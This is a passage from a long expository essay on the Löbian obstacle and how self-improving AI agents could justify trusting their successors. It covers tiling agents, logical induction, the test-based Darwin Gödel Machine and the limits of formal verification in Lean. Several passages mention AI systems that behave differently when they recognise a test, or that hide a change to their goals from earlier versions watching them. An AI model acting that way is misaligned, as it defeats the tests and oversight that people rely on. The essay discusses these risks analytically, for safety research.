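where $\text{Con}(T_{n+1})$ means that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent.

The proof that $T_0$ is consistent starts from the assumption that set theory is inconsistent. Let $n$ be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in it. Then $\psi(n)$ is false, so the extra axiom of $T_n$ has no effect and $T_n$ proves only what Peano arithmetic proves. $T_{n-1}$ adds that Peano arithmetic is consistent, $T_{n-2}$ adds that $T_{n-1}$ is consistent, and so on up to $T_0$. Set theory proves that all these systems are consistent, so it proves "if set theory is inconsistent, then $T_0$ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if $T_0$ is inconsistent, then set theory is consistent".

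If $T_0$ really were inconsistent, set theory could prove this by a line-by-line check of the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, set theory would then be inconsistent. So if set theory is consistent, $T_0$ is too. So are the later systems, because a contradiction in any of them would lead to one in the system before it. Every added axiom is therefore true.

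An agent can trust its successor's system about claims such as "the reservoir never overflows" if it has proved that system consistent. If the claim were false, the reservoir would overflow at some particular minute, and, provided the environment is computable, the successor's system could prove this by simulating events up to that minute. If the system also proved that the reservoir never overflows, it would contradict itself. This argument doesn't cover "somebody will press the button eventually", because no finite simulation can show that nobody ever will, so it doesn't justify the reasoning in the procrastination paradox.

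Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that compare discounted rewards. The total discounted reward still possible after a given time shrinks towards zero as that time gets later. An agent can therefore restate "this plan is at least as good as the default" as a series of claims about finite periods, each of which it can check by calculation. This requires the rewards and discount factors to be computable.

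Later work in logic shows how much each theory in an endless chain can prove about the reliability of the next. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with proving that there are endless chains of sound theories in which each theory proves the next consistent. The paper also discusses two stronger properties, 1-consistency and 2-consistency. A 1-consistent theory is always right when it proves that something will happen at some time, such as somebody pressing a button. A 2-consistent theory is also right when it proves that something will be true from some time onwards, such as that a reservoir will eventually stop overflowing for good.

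There are computable endless chains of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the next 1-consistent. If an agent relied on such a chain and proved that somebody would later press a button, the proof would be correct, so the agent would not wait forever. But an earlier theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh implies that no computer program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, each system trusts the next about everything, which includes 2-consistency. So no other condition $\psi(n)$ could have made their chain sound.

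The chains that do exist are rather artificial. Łełyk and Walsh write that constructions of such sequences "generally involve self-reference or other *ad hoc* tricks", and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone.

### One system with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other way around the obstacle, called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. They add a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number whose value the system doesn't specify. For every statement $S$, which may mention $\kappa$, they add the axiom

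$$\kappa>0\to\big(\Box S(\kappa)\to S(\kappa-1)\big).$$

If the system proves a claim about $\kappa$, it can conclude that the claim holds for $\kappa - 1$, unless $\kappa$ is zero.

Suppose the reservoir program's goal is to prevent an overflow for the next $\kappa$ days, and its copy would take over tomorrow. The copy acts only if it proves that there will be no overflow for $\kappa$ days from tomorrow. From this, the old program can conclude only that there will be no overflow for $\kappa-1$ days from tomorrow. With a separate proof that today is safe, the old program can prove that there will be no overflow for $\kappa$ days from today, which meets its goal. The copy can use the same argument to approve its own successor.

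The new axioms are consistent with every value of $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0, they have no effect. If they are true when $\kappa$ is $n$, then everything the system proves is true for that value, which makes the axioms true for $n+1$. Any theorem that mentions $\kappa$ is therefore true for every value of $\kappa$, so the reservoir is safe for any finite number of days.

This avoids both the loss of strength and the false theorems, but it's unclear what $\kappa$ would mean to the agent. For example, people who want a reservoir to be safe don't want it to be safe for only an unspecified number of days. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the system as a technical demonstration that the obstacle is avoidable, not as a way for a real agent to represent its beliefs.

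Other researchers have changed the notion of proof or belief. Weaver adds a predicate meaning "assertible" to Peano arithmetic and doesn't assume that every statement either is or isn't assertible. Any sound system of this kind in effect verifies its own soundness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose beliefs are consistent but who can believe something without believing that they believe it, so the proof of Löb's theorem fails at line 5. This may be a more realistic model of people, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on ordinary proofs, because fact C holds for provability in any system that contains Peano arithmetic.

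### A limit on one design and a suggestion about safe AI

Suppose an agent acts only on proofs in a single consistent system, its successor uses the same system, and the agent has to approve the successor's decisions without predicting them. Löb's theorem shows that the agent can't justify the handover by proving that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. The theorem doesn't imply that such an agent is dangerous. The reservoir program that rejected its faster copy was still safe, and the flood came from a rule that made approval too easy.

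Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also suggested that understanding this problem would help people build AI systems that can improve themselves safely. In *New report* (2015), which announced a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented reliable reasoning about future versions as one part of keeping a self-improving system aligned with human interests. Neither Löb's theorem nor the workarounds prove that this research will be useful.

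Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work," and he did not claim that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building advanced AI. He defended the paper by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who doesn't know how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is too confused to build a chess program, even though that knowledge is a long way from building Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. He admitted that he couldn't be certain the analogy held for self-improving AI. The ideal chess method searches every line of play to the end, and Deep Blue did part of that search. The analogy supports work on the Löbian obstacle only if real self-improving systems would similarly use some limited form of the tiling agent's reasoning, and critics of the paper doubted that they would.

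## The dispute over whether self-improving systems would rely on proofs

The Löbian obstacle affects an agent that accepts a successor only if it can prove, in its own formal system, that the successor's decisions will be good. It matters for real AI only if careful self-improving systems would work roughly this way. Three researchers debated whether it does in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. The post listed discoveries that could have come decades earlier, including a 2013 result by Paul Christiano and others about systems that assign probabilities to statements about themselves. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, replied that MIRI had oversold this result and that the obstacle behind it was probably not a real problem. Benja Fallenstein defended the research. Christiano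 agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's importance, but thought Steinhardt was missing part of the point.

### Proving facts about programs

Steinhardt gave two reasons for doubt. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. He also pointed out that researchers in program analysis routinely prove useful facts about programs, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

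Steinhardt sketched how a program could use approximation to check a new method for choosing its actions. The program divides the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, lists every move between pieces that might happen, and checks the resulting diagram. The list may include moves that never happen, but it mustn't leave out any that can.

The reservoir program from the discussion of Löb's theorem could use this method. Suppose the dam is 10 metres high, rain raises the water by less than 1 metre a day, and fully open gates stop any rise. The water levels can be divided into three pieces: below 8 metres, from 8 to 9, and above 9. The proposed successor opens every gate fully on any day that starts with the water at 8 metres or more. If the water starts the day in the lowest piece, it can rise no higher than the middle piece that day, and if it starts in the middle piece, it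 can't rise. So water that starts below 9 metres stays below 9 metres. This proof uses one rule in the successor's code and doesn't depend on what the successor can prove.

However, the check rejects some safe successors, such as one that keeps the gates closed at 8.5 metres because it has correctly predicted a dry week. Steinhardt thought this was acceptable, since the system chooses which successors to propose and can pick ones that are easy to check. Another commenter, who worked in the field, objected that Steinhardt made undecidability sound too harmless. Researchers often avoid it by designing programming languages in which it can't arise, which means giving up on analysing all possible programs.

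Fallenstein answered that the Löbian obstacle arises because an agent can't approve changes whose safety depends on its successor's own good reasoning. The obstacle has little to do with undecidability, and nobody at MIRI minded if an agent rejected a few safe changes because it couldn't prove them safe. Fallenstein imagined an AI system that builds a second, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The first system can't inspect the millionth one's rules, which will rest on design principles that the first doesn't understand. It has to argue in general terms that each generation will build only safe successors, and to do so it must trust proofs it hasn't seen.

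Another commenter suggested a case that needs less trust. An AI system controls a robotic arm in a box that contains baking ingredients and a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The system may rewrite its own code, including the module, if the module approves. The module could surely approve replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one, but it is less clear whether it could approve the changes needed for a large improvement.

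Steinhardt's approach works well when a simple condition on the system's outputs guarantees safety, as with the gates. Every later version can then keep the 8-metre rule while the rest of the program changes. Fallenstein worried about systems for which nobody can write such a condition, because they would act in the outside world in ways their designers hadn't foreseen. Fallenstein also admitted being unable to describe a real self-rewriting system that runs into the obstacle, since nobody could yet describe any general AI system that works in the real world. Steinhardt's main complaint was that the case for the research was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew were evidence against it.

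### How much confidence each change needs

Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids Löb's theorem, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Suppose a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected it either to end up with different values or to stop early because it couldn't be confident enough to continue. To have a 99% chance of keeping its values through a billion independent changes, it could accept a risk of only about one in 100 billion for each. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach such confidence for most of the changes.

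In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital, Christiano disputed the idea that a self-improving system would need to make billions of changes safely. Ten successive improvements of 30% make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and he argued that by then its ability to design AI would have made the earlier work obsolete. He therefore thought people should talk about "tens" of changes at most. With 30 changes, a 99% chance of overall success allows a risk of failure of about one in 3,000 per change.

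A system could also collect small changes and release them in batches. If it waits until they add up to a 30% improvement, it always runs at more than $1/1.3$, or about 77%, of the speed it would have if it released each change immediately. Christiano pointed out that related changes tend to fail together, so the risk of a batch can be far below the sum of the separate risks.

He also thought the most worrying kind of error was rare, because it would have to change what the program aims at while leaving it working almost exactly as intended, and the new program would then have to hide the change. Earlier versions could watch their successors for signs of this. These are good reasons to expect testing and supervision to catch most errors, but they don't show that the risk per change would be as low as one in 3,000, and tests are worst at finding the hidden kind of error.

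Christiano's more basic argument was that an agent can judge a successor as it judges anything else, by estimating how good the results of building it would be and going ahead if the estimate is high enough. An agent that shares people's values and estimates results as well as people do would judge the successor correctly, so people could leave the problem to the agent. This would make the obstacle much less urgent, but the argument assumes an agent that already has the right values and good judgement.

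In the discussion with Steinhardt, Christiano nevertheless defended the research question. He argued that no formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People seem to reason this way, so there is something about good reasoning that nobody yet understands. He thought filling that gap might be worthwhile even if practical systems never run into it.

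### An outside review

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed the research programme that included this work. It asked four technical advisers and eight academics to assess recent MIRI results, and one staff member spent about 100 hours studying the programme. Two of the advisers, Christiano and Steinhardt, had already questioned the importance of the obstacle, although Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

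Only one of the five results was about systems that reason about themselves. In it, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a limited form of self-trust into a theorem prover, a program that checks and helps to construct proofs. The external reviewer found this technically impressive. Overall, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI had made limited progress and that its programme had less potential to reduce the risks from AI than other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

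Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering and rejecting a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It said its assessment was uncertain, that MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, and that a grant would increase the number and variety of people working on it. The following year Daniel Dewey, who had studied the programme for Open Philanthropy, estimated a roughly 10% chance that such work would be very helpful. One of his reasons was that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system.

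*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) quotes and answers the reviewers. One expected probabilistic reasoners to avoid the obstacle by judging their own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use to judge theirs. Another expected agents to rely mainly on heuristics and to use logic only when it was useful. Soares agreed that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and wrote that building them out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". But he argued that a heuristic probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that wouldn't work.

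That argument assumes that heuristics for self-trust would approximate proof. A person who trusts their own arithmetic because it has usually been right, for example, isn't approximating a proof that arithmetic is sound. Soares's point would still apply if trust based on experience had paradoxes of its own, and he noted that self-referential paradoxes aren't limited to logic.

A third suggestion was to add enough axioms to cover any chosen finite number of generations. Soares replied that this would treat a symptom, when the aim was to use the symptom to understand what was missing from theories of reasoning. He thought the main disagreement was about how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, a question that Löb's theorem doesn't address.

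### Probabilities in place of proofs

Yudkowsky knew that the tiling paper's methods wouldn't carry over directly to agents that use probabilities. Logic is monotonic, meaning that adding axioms never removes a theorem, whereas new evidence can lower a probability. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that proof-based agents were one of a vast number of possible models of AI, so work on them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over from one design to another, and that explaining exactly why a method fails for probabilistic agents is progress.

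The 2013 result that Muehlhauser had praised was a first attempt at the probabilistic case. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define its own truth. If it could, it would contain a sentence that says of itself that it isn't true, and that sentence would be true exactly if it weren't. They asked whether a system could instead have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle requires that, for every statement $S$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

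$$a<P(S)<b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(\text{“}a<P(S)<b\text{”}\big)=1.$$

If the system gives a statement a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that it does so.

Let $S$ be the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If $P(S)$ were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of $S$, which contradicts the low probability. If $P(S)$ were above 0.5, the system would be certain of that too, and so certain that $S$ is false, again a contradiction. So $P(S)$ must be exactly 0.5. This avoids the paradox because the system is certain that $P(S)$ lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits around 0.5, but needn't be certain which side of 0.5 it falls on.

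MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Yudkowsky explained in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. A system can also satisfy the principle without believing that it does. The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that such a system must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated in its own language. The 2013 result therefore gives an agent accurate beliefs about its individual probabilities but doesn't let it conclude that its way of forming beliefs is sound.

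### How a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them the longer it runs. For example, before it has calculated a particular distant digit of π, it might assign a probability of about 10% to the digit being 7.

"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning in terms of a market. Each statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. A trader is a program that bets against these prices every day, and it is efficient if its computing time for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept missing a simple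 pattern, some efficient trader could exploit the error indefinitely, so a logical inductor must eventually learn the pattern.

A shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains that a logical inductor doesn't expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. A reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its later beliefs. For example, it could give a statement a probability of 0.5 and be sure that it will later discover the truth and believe the opposite. Its expected later probability would still be 0.5.

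A natural definition of trust is that, on learning that it will later give $S$ a probability above $p$, the reasoner should now give $S$ a probability of at least $p$:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(S\mid P_{\text{later}}(S)>p\big)\;\ge\;p.$$

But this requirement is too strong. Let $S$ be the sentence "the later probability of this sentence is below 0.8". A good reasoner who learns that the later probability of $S$ is above 0.8 concludes that $S$ is false and gives it a probability close to 0.

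The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues proved replaces the sharp cut-off at $p$ with a gradual one. Let $f(n)$ be a day after $n$, and let $I_n$ be a number that depends on the probability the inductor will give the statement $S_n$ on day $f(n)$. If that probability is $p_n$ or less, $I_n$ is 0. If it is at least $p_n+\delta_n$, $I_n$ is 1. Between these two values, $I_n$ rises in a straight line. Then

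$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(S_n)\,I_n\big]\;\gtrsim_n\;p_n\,\mathbb{E}_n[I_n],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$ and $\mathbf{1}(S_n)$ is 1 if $S_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. The sign $\gtrsim_n$ means that any amount by which the left side falls short shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. An efficient program must be able to list the statements $S_n$, the thresholds $p_n$ and the widths $\delta_n$.

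Suppose $p_n$ is 0.8, and the inductor gives a 30% chance that it will later be clearly more than 80% sure of $S_n$ and a 70% chance that it will be less than 80% sure. The right side is then $0.8\times0.3=0.24$, so the inductor's current probability that $S_n$ is true and that it will be that confident must be at least 24%, apart from the vanishing error. This means it currently estimates that it will be right at least 80% of the time when it is that confident.

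The self-referring sentence no longer causes a problem. Its price on the day it refers to approaches 0.8. If that price is 0.8001 and $\delta_n$ is 0.01, $I_n$ is only 0.01. The left side is zero because the sentence is false whenever the price is above 0.8. The right side is $0.8\times0.01=0.008$, and it approaches zero as the price approaches 0.8.

This is a form of self-trust, and it doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never has to prove that its conclusions are true. But it holds only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the bounds on how fast the errors shrink are poor. The self-trust theorem therefore doesn't rule out a serious mistake on any particular day, such as the day an agent replaces itself. It also covers only the same inductor's later beliefs, so an agent would need a further argument to trust a successor with a different design, or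 to expect it to keep the same goals. The algorithm itself uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions.

A reviewer quoted by Soares had made a similar criticism of an earlier MIRI paper. A system that is guaranteed to correct its mistakes with more computation can still be dangerously overconfident with the computation it has. Logical induction nevertheless improved Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed the result very favorably. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research's value.

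### Tiling without Löb's theorem

Abram Demski, who has continued the work on tiling agents, has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks that results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious. He considers it a mistake to look for a logical proof that every action is safe. He would rather prove, under the most reasonable assumptions possible, that a whole system has certain safety properties and that its successors will keep them, and then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly false.

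Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to help explain how agents can cooperate, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem in that explanation with a related result, Payor's lemma. According to the lemma, if a system proves $\Box(\Box S\to S)\to S$, it also proves $S$. The proof doesn't require a self-referring sentence or the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable.

In an online exchange, another researcher asked Demski whether the problem of self-trust is worth its extra difficulty. The researcher preferred systems with a fixed meta-level, in which the part that learns can become very capable but can't rewrite its learning procedure. They thought current deep learning fit this description, since developers choose the training algorithm and the network doesn't rewrite it. Such a system could improve a great deal without having to approve a new version of its learning procedure.

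Demski was less optimistic, because people who don't know what algorithm the network has learned can't rule out that it contains an agent with its own views about self-improvement. Proving what the training would eventually converge to doesn't help much, because convergence takes too long in any interesting system. The other researcher replied that a good guarantee would have to show that every such part of the network was too limited to start improving itself, and agreed that this would be very hard. A fixed meta-level removes the need for one kind of self-trust, but people still have to know what the system has learned to do.

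### Accepting changes on test results

Some recent self-improving systems don't use proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took inspiration from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced its proofs with tests. They did this because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system would help, not because of Löb's theorem. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the training of its language model.

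The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrites only the program, and the language model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the records of its tests, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

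After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. When the original agent made all the changes instead, progress slowed early, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

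The gains carried over to another language model and another benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best one scored 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never been tested on during development.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, which a Gödel machine would never accept. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the agent.

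Tests give direct evidence of how an agent performs, including effects that nobody could have derived from its code. But their precision is limited, and if an agent solves half of 200 tasks, its true success rate could easily be 7 percentage points higher or lower. Picking the highest-scoring of many agents also favors lucky ones. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the first agent's score hardly changed. Luck in the selection probably explains part of that drop.

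Rare faults are even harder to detect. A fault that appears in one task out of 1,000 has an 82% chance of never appearing in 200 tests. To be reasonably sure that a fault occurs less than once in 100 billion tasks, the level of risk in Fallenstein's argument, a tester would need around 300 billion tests without a failure. Even those tests would cover only similar tasks, and an agent that behaved differently when it recognised a test could pass them all. A proof could cover every case, but only if somebody can define the property and exactly describe the environment.

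Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change and found no sign of harmful behaviour. The agents couldn't alter the tests or the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive, so the system never had to depend on the agents' own assessments of their successors.

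The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by contrast, guides its search with a measure based on whole lineages of agents, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other self-improving systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A test score for the current version of such a system is weaker evidence about later versions, which may produce their successors differently.

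## How assumptions are tested when a proof is beyond doubt

Mathematicians usually check proofs like those in the four cases by reading them. A proof assistant such as Lean lets a computer check them instead. Someone writes the definitions, assumptions, conclusion and proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If the check succeeds and the kernel works properly, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But because the kernel checks only the formal text, it can't determine whether the definitions capture the intended concepts or whether a real system meets the assumptions.

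### A provable statement with the wrong meaning

Suppose a student writes that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. This is false, because $3^{x+2}$ is $9\times5=45$. Lean nevertheless accepts a proof of this version:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

The first bracket makes $x$ a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), the second contains the assumption, and the conclusion comes after the last colon. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$. An assumption that is never true implies anything, so the theorem would still hold if any other number replaced 51. The student meant $x$ to be a real number, about 1.46.

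*FaithformBench* (2026) reports an error of this kind by Kimina, a program that translates mathematical text into Lean. Kimina made $x$ a real number when the text contained the correct number, 45, but a natural number when the experimenters changed 45 to 51. The change of type turned a false claim into a provable one.

A safety theorem can be true only because its condition is never met. Suppose engineers prove that a heater switches off whenever its sensor reads more than 255 degrees, in a model that stores readings as whole numbers from 0 to 255. No reading in the model is above 255, so the theorem holds for every heater, including one that never switches off.

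According to *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026), Lean rejects every badly formed translation, such as one that uses an unknown name, but accepts any well-formed one, whatever its author intended. A translator might write that a series has a finite sum when the original claim is only that a sequence has a limit. The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has the limit 1, but the sum of its terms grows without bound. Other translators reverse an inequality or drop an assumption. *FormalRx* (2026) sorts such errors into 28 categories.

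### How often translation changes the meaning

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps and 22 out of 117 incorrect ones, so it was least reliable on the steps that most needed checking. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out an operation so that two matrices no longer had compatible sizes. The system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong, but Lean rejected these steps as written, and the system corrected the slips while revising the steps until Lean accepted them.

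Human-made labels and automatic judges can miss such changes too. *Fyan* (2026) reports a recheck of 300 translations from an existing benchmark, which found that 56 translations labelled as consistent with the original text were not. It found no errors in the other direction. Some of these disagreements arose because the recheck used a stricter standard, which allowed only rewordings that a reader can recognise at a glance. *Fyan* also explains that missed errors are serious because, once Lean has accepted a proof of the wrong statement, later proofs can build on it and nobody has a reason to check that statement again.

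In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) try to catch errors in translating statements into Lean by testing what the translations imply. Their program writes probes, which are statements that the original text should or shouldn't imply, and uses Lean to check whether the translation implies them. On a benchmark with deliberately altered translations, the program caught 89.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 3.0% of the right ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the wrong ones. If 100 out of 1,000 translations were wrong, the program would miss about 10 of them and reject 27 correct ones, so somebody would still have to read the statements that matter most.

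### Where verified software fails

Software provides better evidence about where errors lie, because engineers can run a verified program and see what goes wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several computers and has a computer-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense.

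| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a single network read returns a whole request, and crashed when only part of one had arrived. |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 | IronFleet's build tool approved any program, however wrong, if the prover had crashed. |
| Specification | 2 | A test for Chapar could never fail. |
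| The protocols that coordinate the copies | 0 | |

In the faulty Chapar test, one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded", and another user reads the post. The second user should then be able to see the photo. The test was supposed to check that the photo was there, but it only repeated the previous line's check that the post was there.

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Its code carried out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include exactly-once execution.

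One crash happened in a function generated from verified code. If one of Verdi's copies fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory, which the proof had treated as unlimited.

The team spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for protocol bugs, but found none in the three verified prototypes. In a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs, it found 12 protocol bugs. So the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they covered, and the bugs that remained were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the verified part. But three prototypes are a small sample, and the team concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed problems elsewhere.

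Fonseca and colleagues also generalized their seven-line change into a method called negative testing. A tool breaks the program on purpose, and if the broken program still passes verification, the specification is probably missing something.

### A theorem about the Fourier transform

Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that mathematicians rarely wrote them. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that OpenAI published a Lean proof when it announced its result on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. According to Scientific American, an AI system from Math, Inc. produced about 120,000 lines of Lean from only a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacted to a run of AI proofs that included the Riemann hypothesis in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Some AI results still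 lack formal proofs, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's October results, marks the ones that have them.

OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform leaves questions to settle even though a computer has checked the proof. The transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about $N\log N$ operations for $N$ samples. In November 2026 OpenAI proved in Lean that the lowest possible number of operations is about $N\sqrt{\log N}$.

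Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the theorem is about linear circuits. Each gate takes two available values, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. Efficiency is measured by the number of gates. The constants can be as large as the designer likes, and the measure leaves out moving data and reading memory, which take up most of the time in real programs. With a million samples, the new result replaces a factor of about 20 with one of about 4.5, so the improvement is at most four- or fivefold, before any overhead hidden in the new method. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the old method.

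In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that about $N\log N$ gates are necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than 1 in absolute value. Both theorems are correct. OpenAI's theorem shows that Morgenstern's limit on the constants was crucial in Solow's sense, because far fewer gates are enough without it. OpenAI also proved that its lower bound still holds if the circuit's output differs from the exact transform in certain limited ways, which is the kind of stability Duhem asked for.

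Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the Lean proof on a home computer, which took about four hours. The blogger also tried a false version of the statement, with an exponent of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the check rejected it. Maier compared the formal statements with the paper and found that they match. This was practical because the statements are short, even though the proof is long.

### What cheap proofs change

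When proofs are easy to produce, choosing the right statement becomes the harder part. A prover can try thousands of wrong proofs without doing any harm because the kernel rejects them all, but no comparable check rejects a wrong statement. Slow proofs also helped people catch bad assumptions, since somebody who spends months on a theorem will probably notice if its assumption is never true. An automatic prover may instead use the contradiction to prove the theorem and finish early.

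In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Nora Ammann writes that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people inspect the specs and assumptions, for example by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. It had also planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it dropped this plan because it expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

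The opposing view is that making proofs easier to produce also makes assumptions easier to examine. Thornley's First Theorem about shutdown buttons has six conditions, which gives $2^6=64$ possible subsets. A person would be unlikely to work through them all, but an automated prover could try to prove the conclusion from each subset and look for a counterexample whenever it couldn't find a proof.

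OpenAI's theorem on matrix multiplication has already been through a similar test. Part of its proof shows that a certain kind of network must be large to detect whether a list contains duplicates. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes a Lean proof that carries this bound over to ordinary logic circuits. The auditors also proved that circuits of moderate size can do the task, so the theorem isn't about an impossible task.

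Each view seems right about a different part of the work. A prover can show which assumptions a conclusion needs, if someone can state the alternatives formally, but not which alternative is true of real systems. For example, proving all 64 variants of Thornley's theorem wouldn't show which of the six conditions a trained agent meets.

### Making the model of the world explicit

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes dividing a safety argument into three components, which makes its assumptions explicit. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The AI system can remain a black box.

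Some researchers argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

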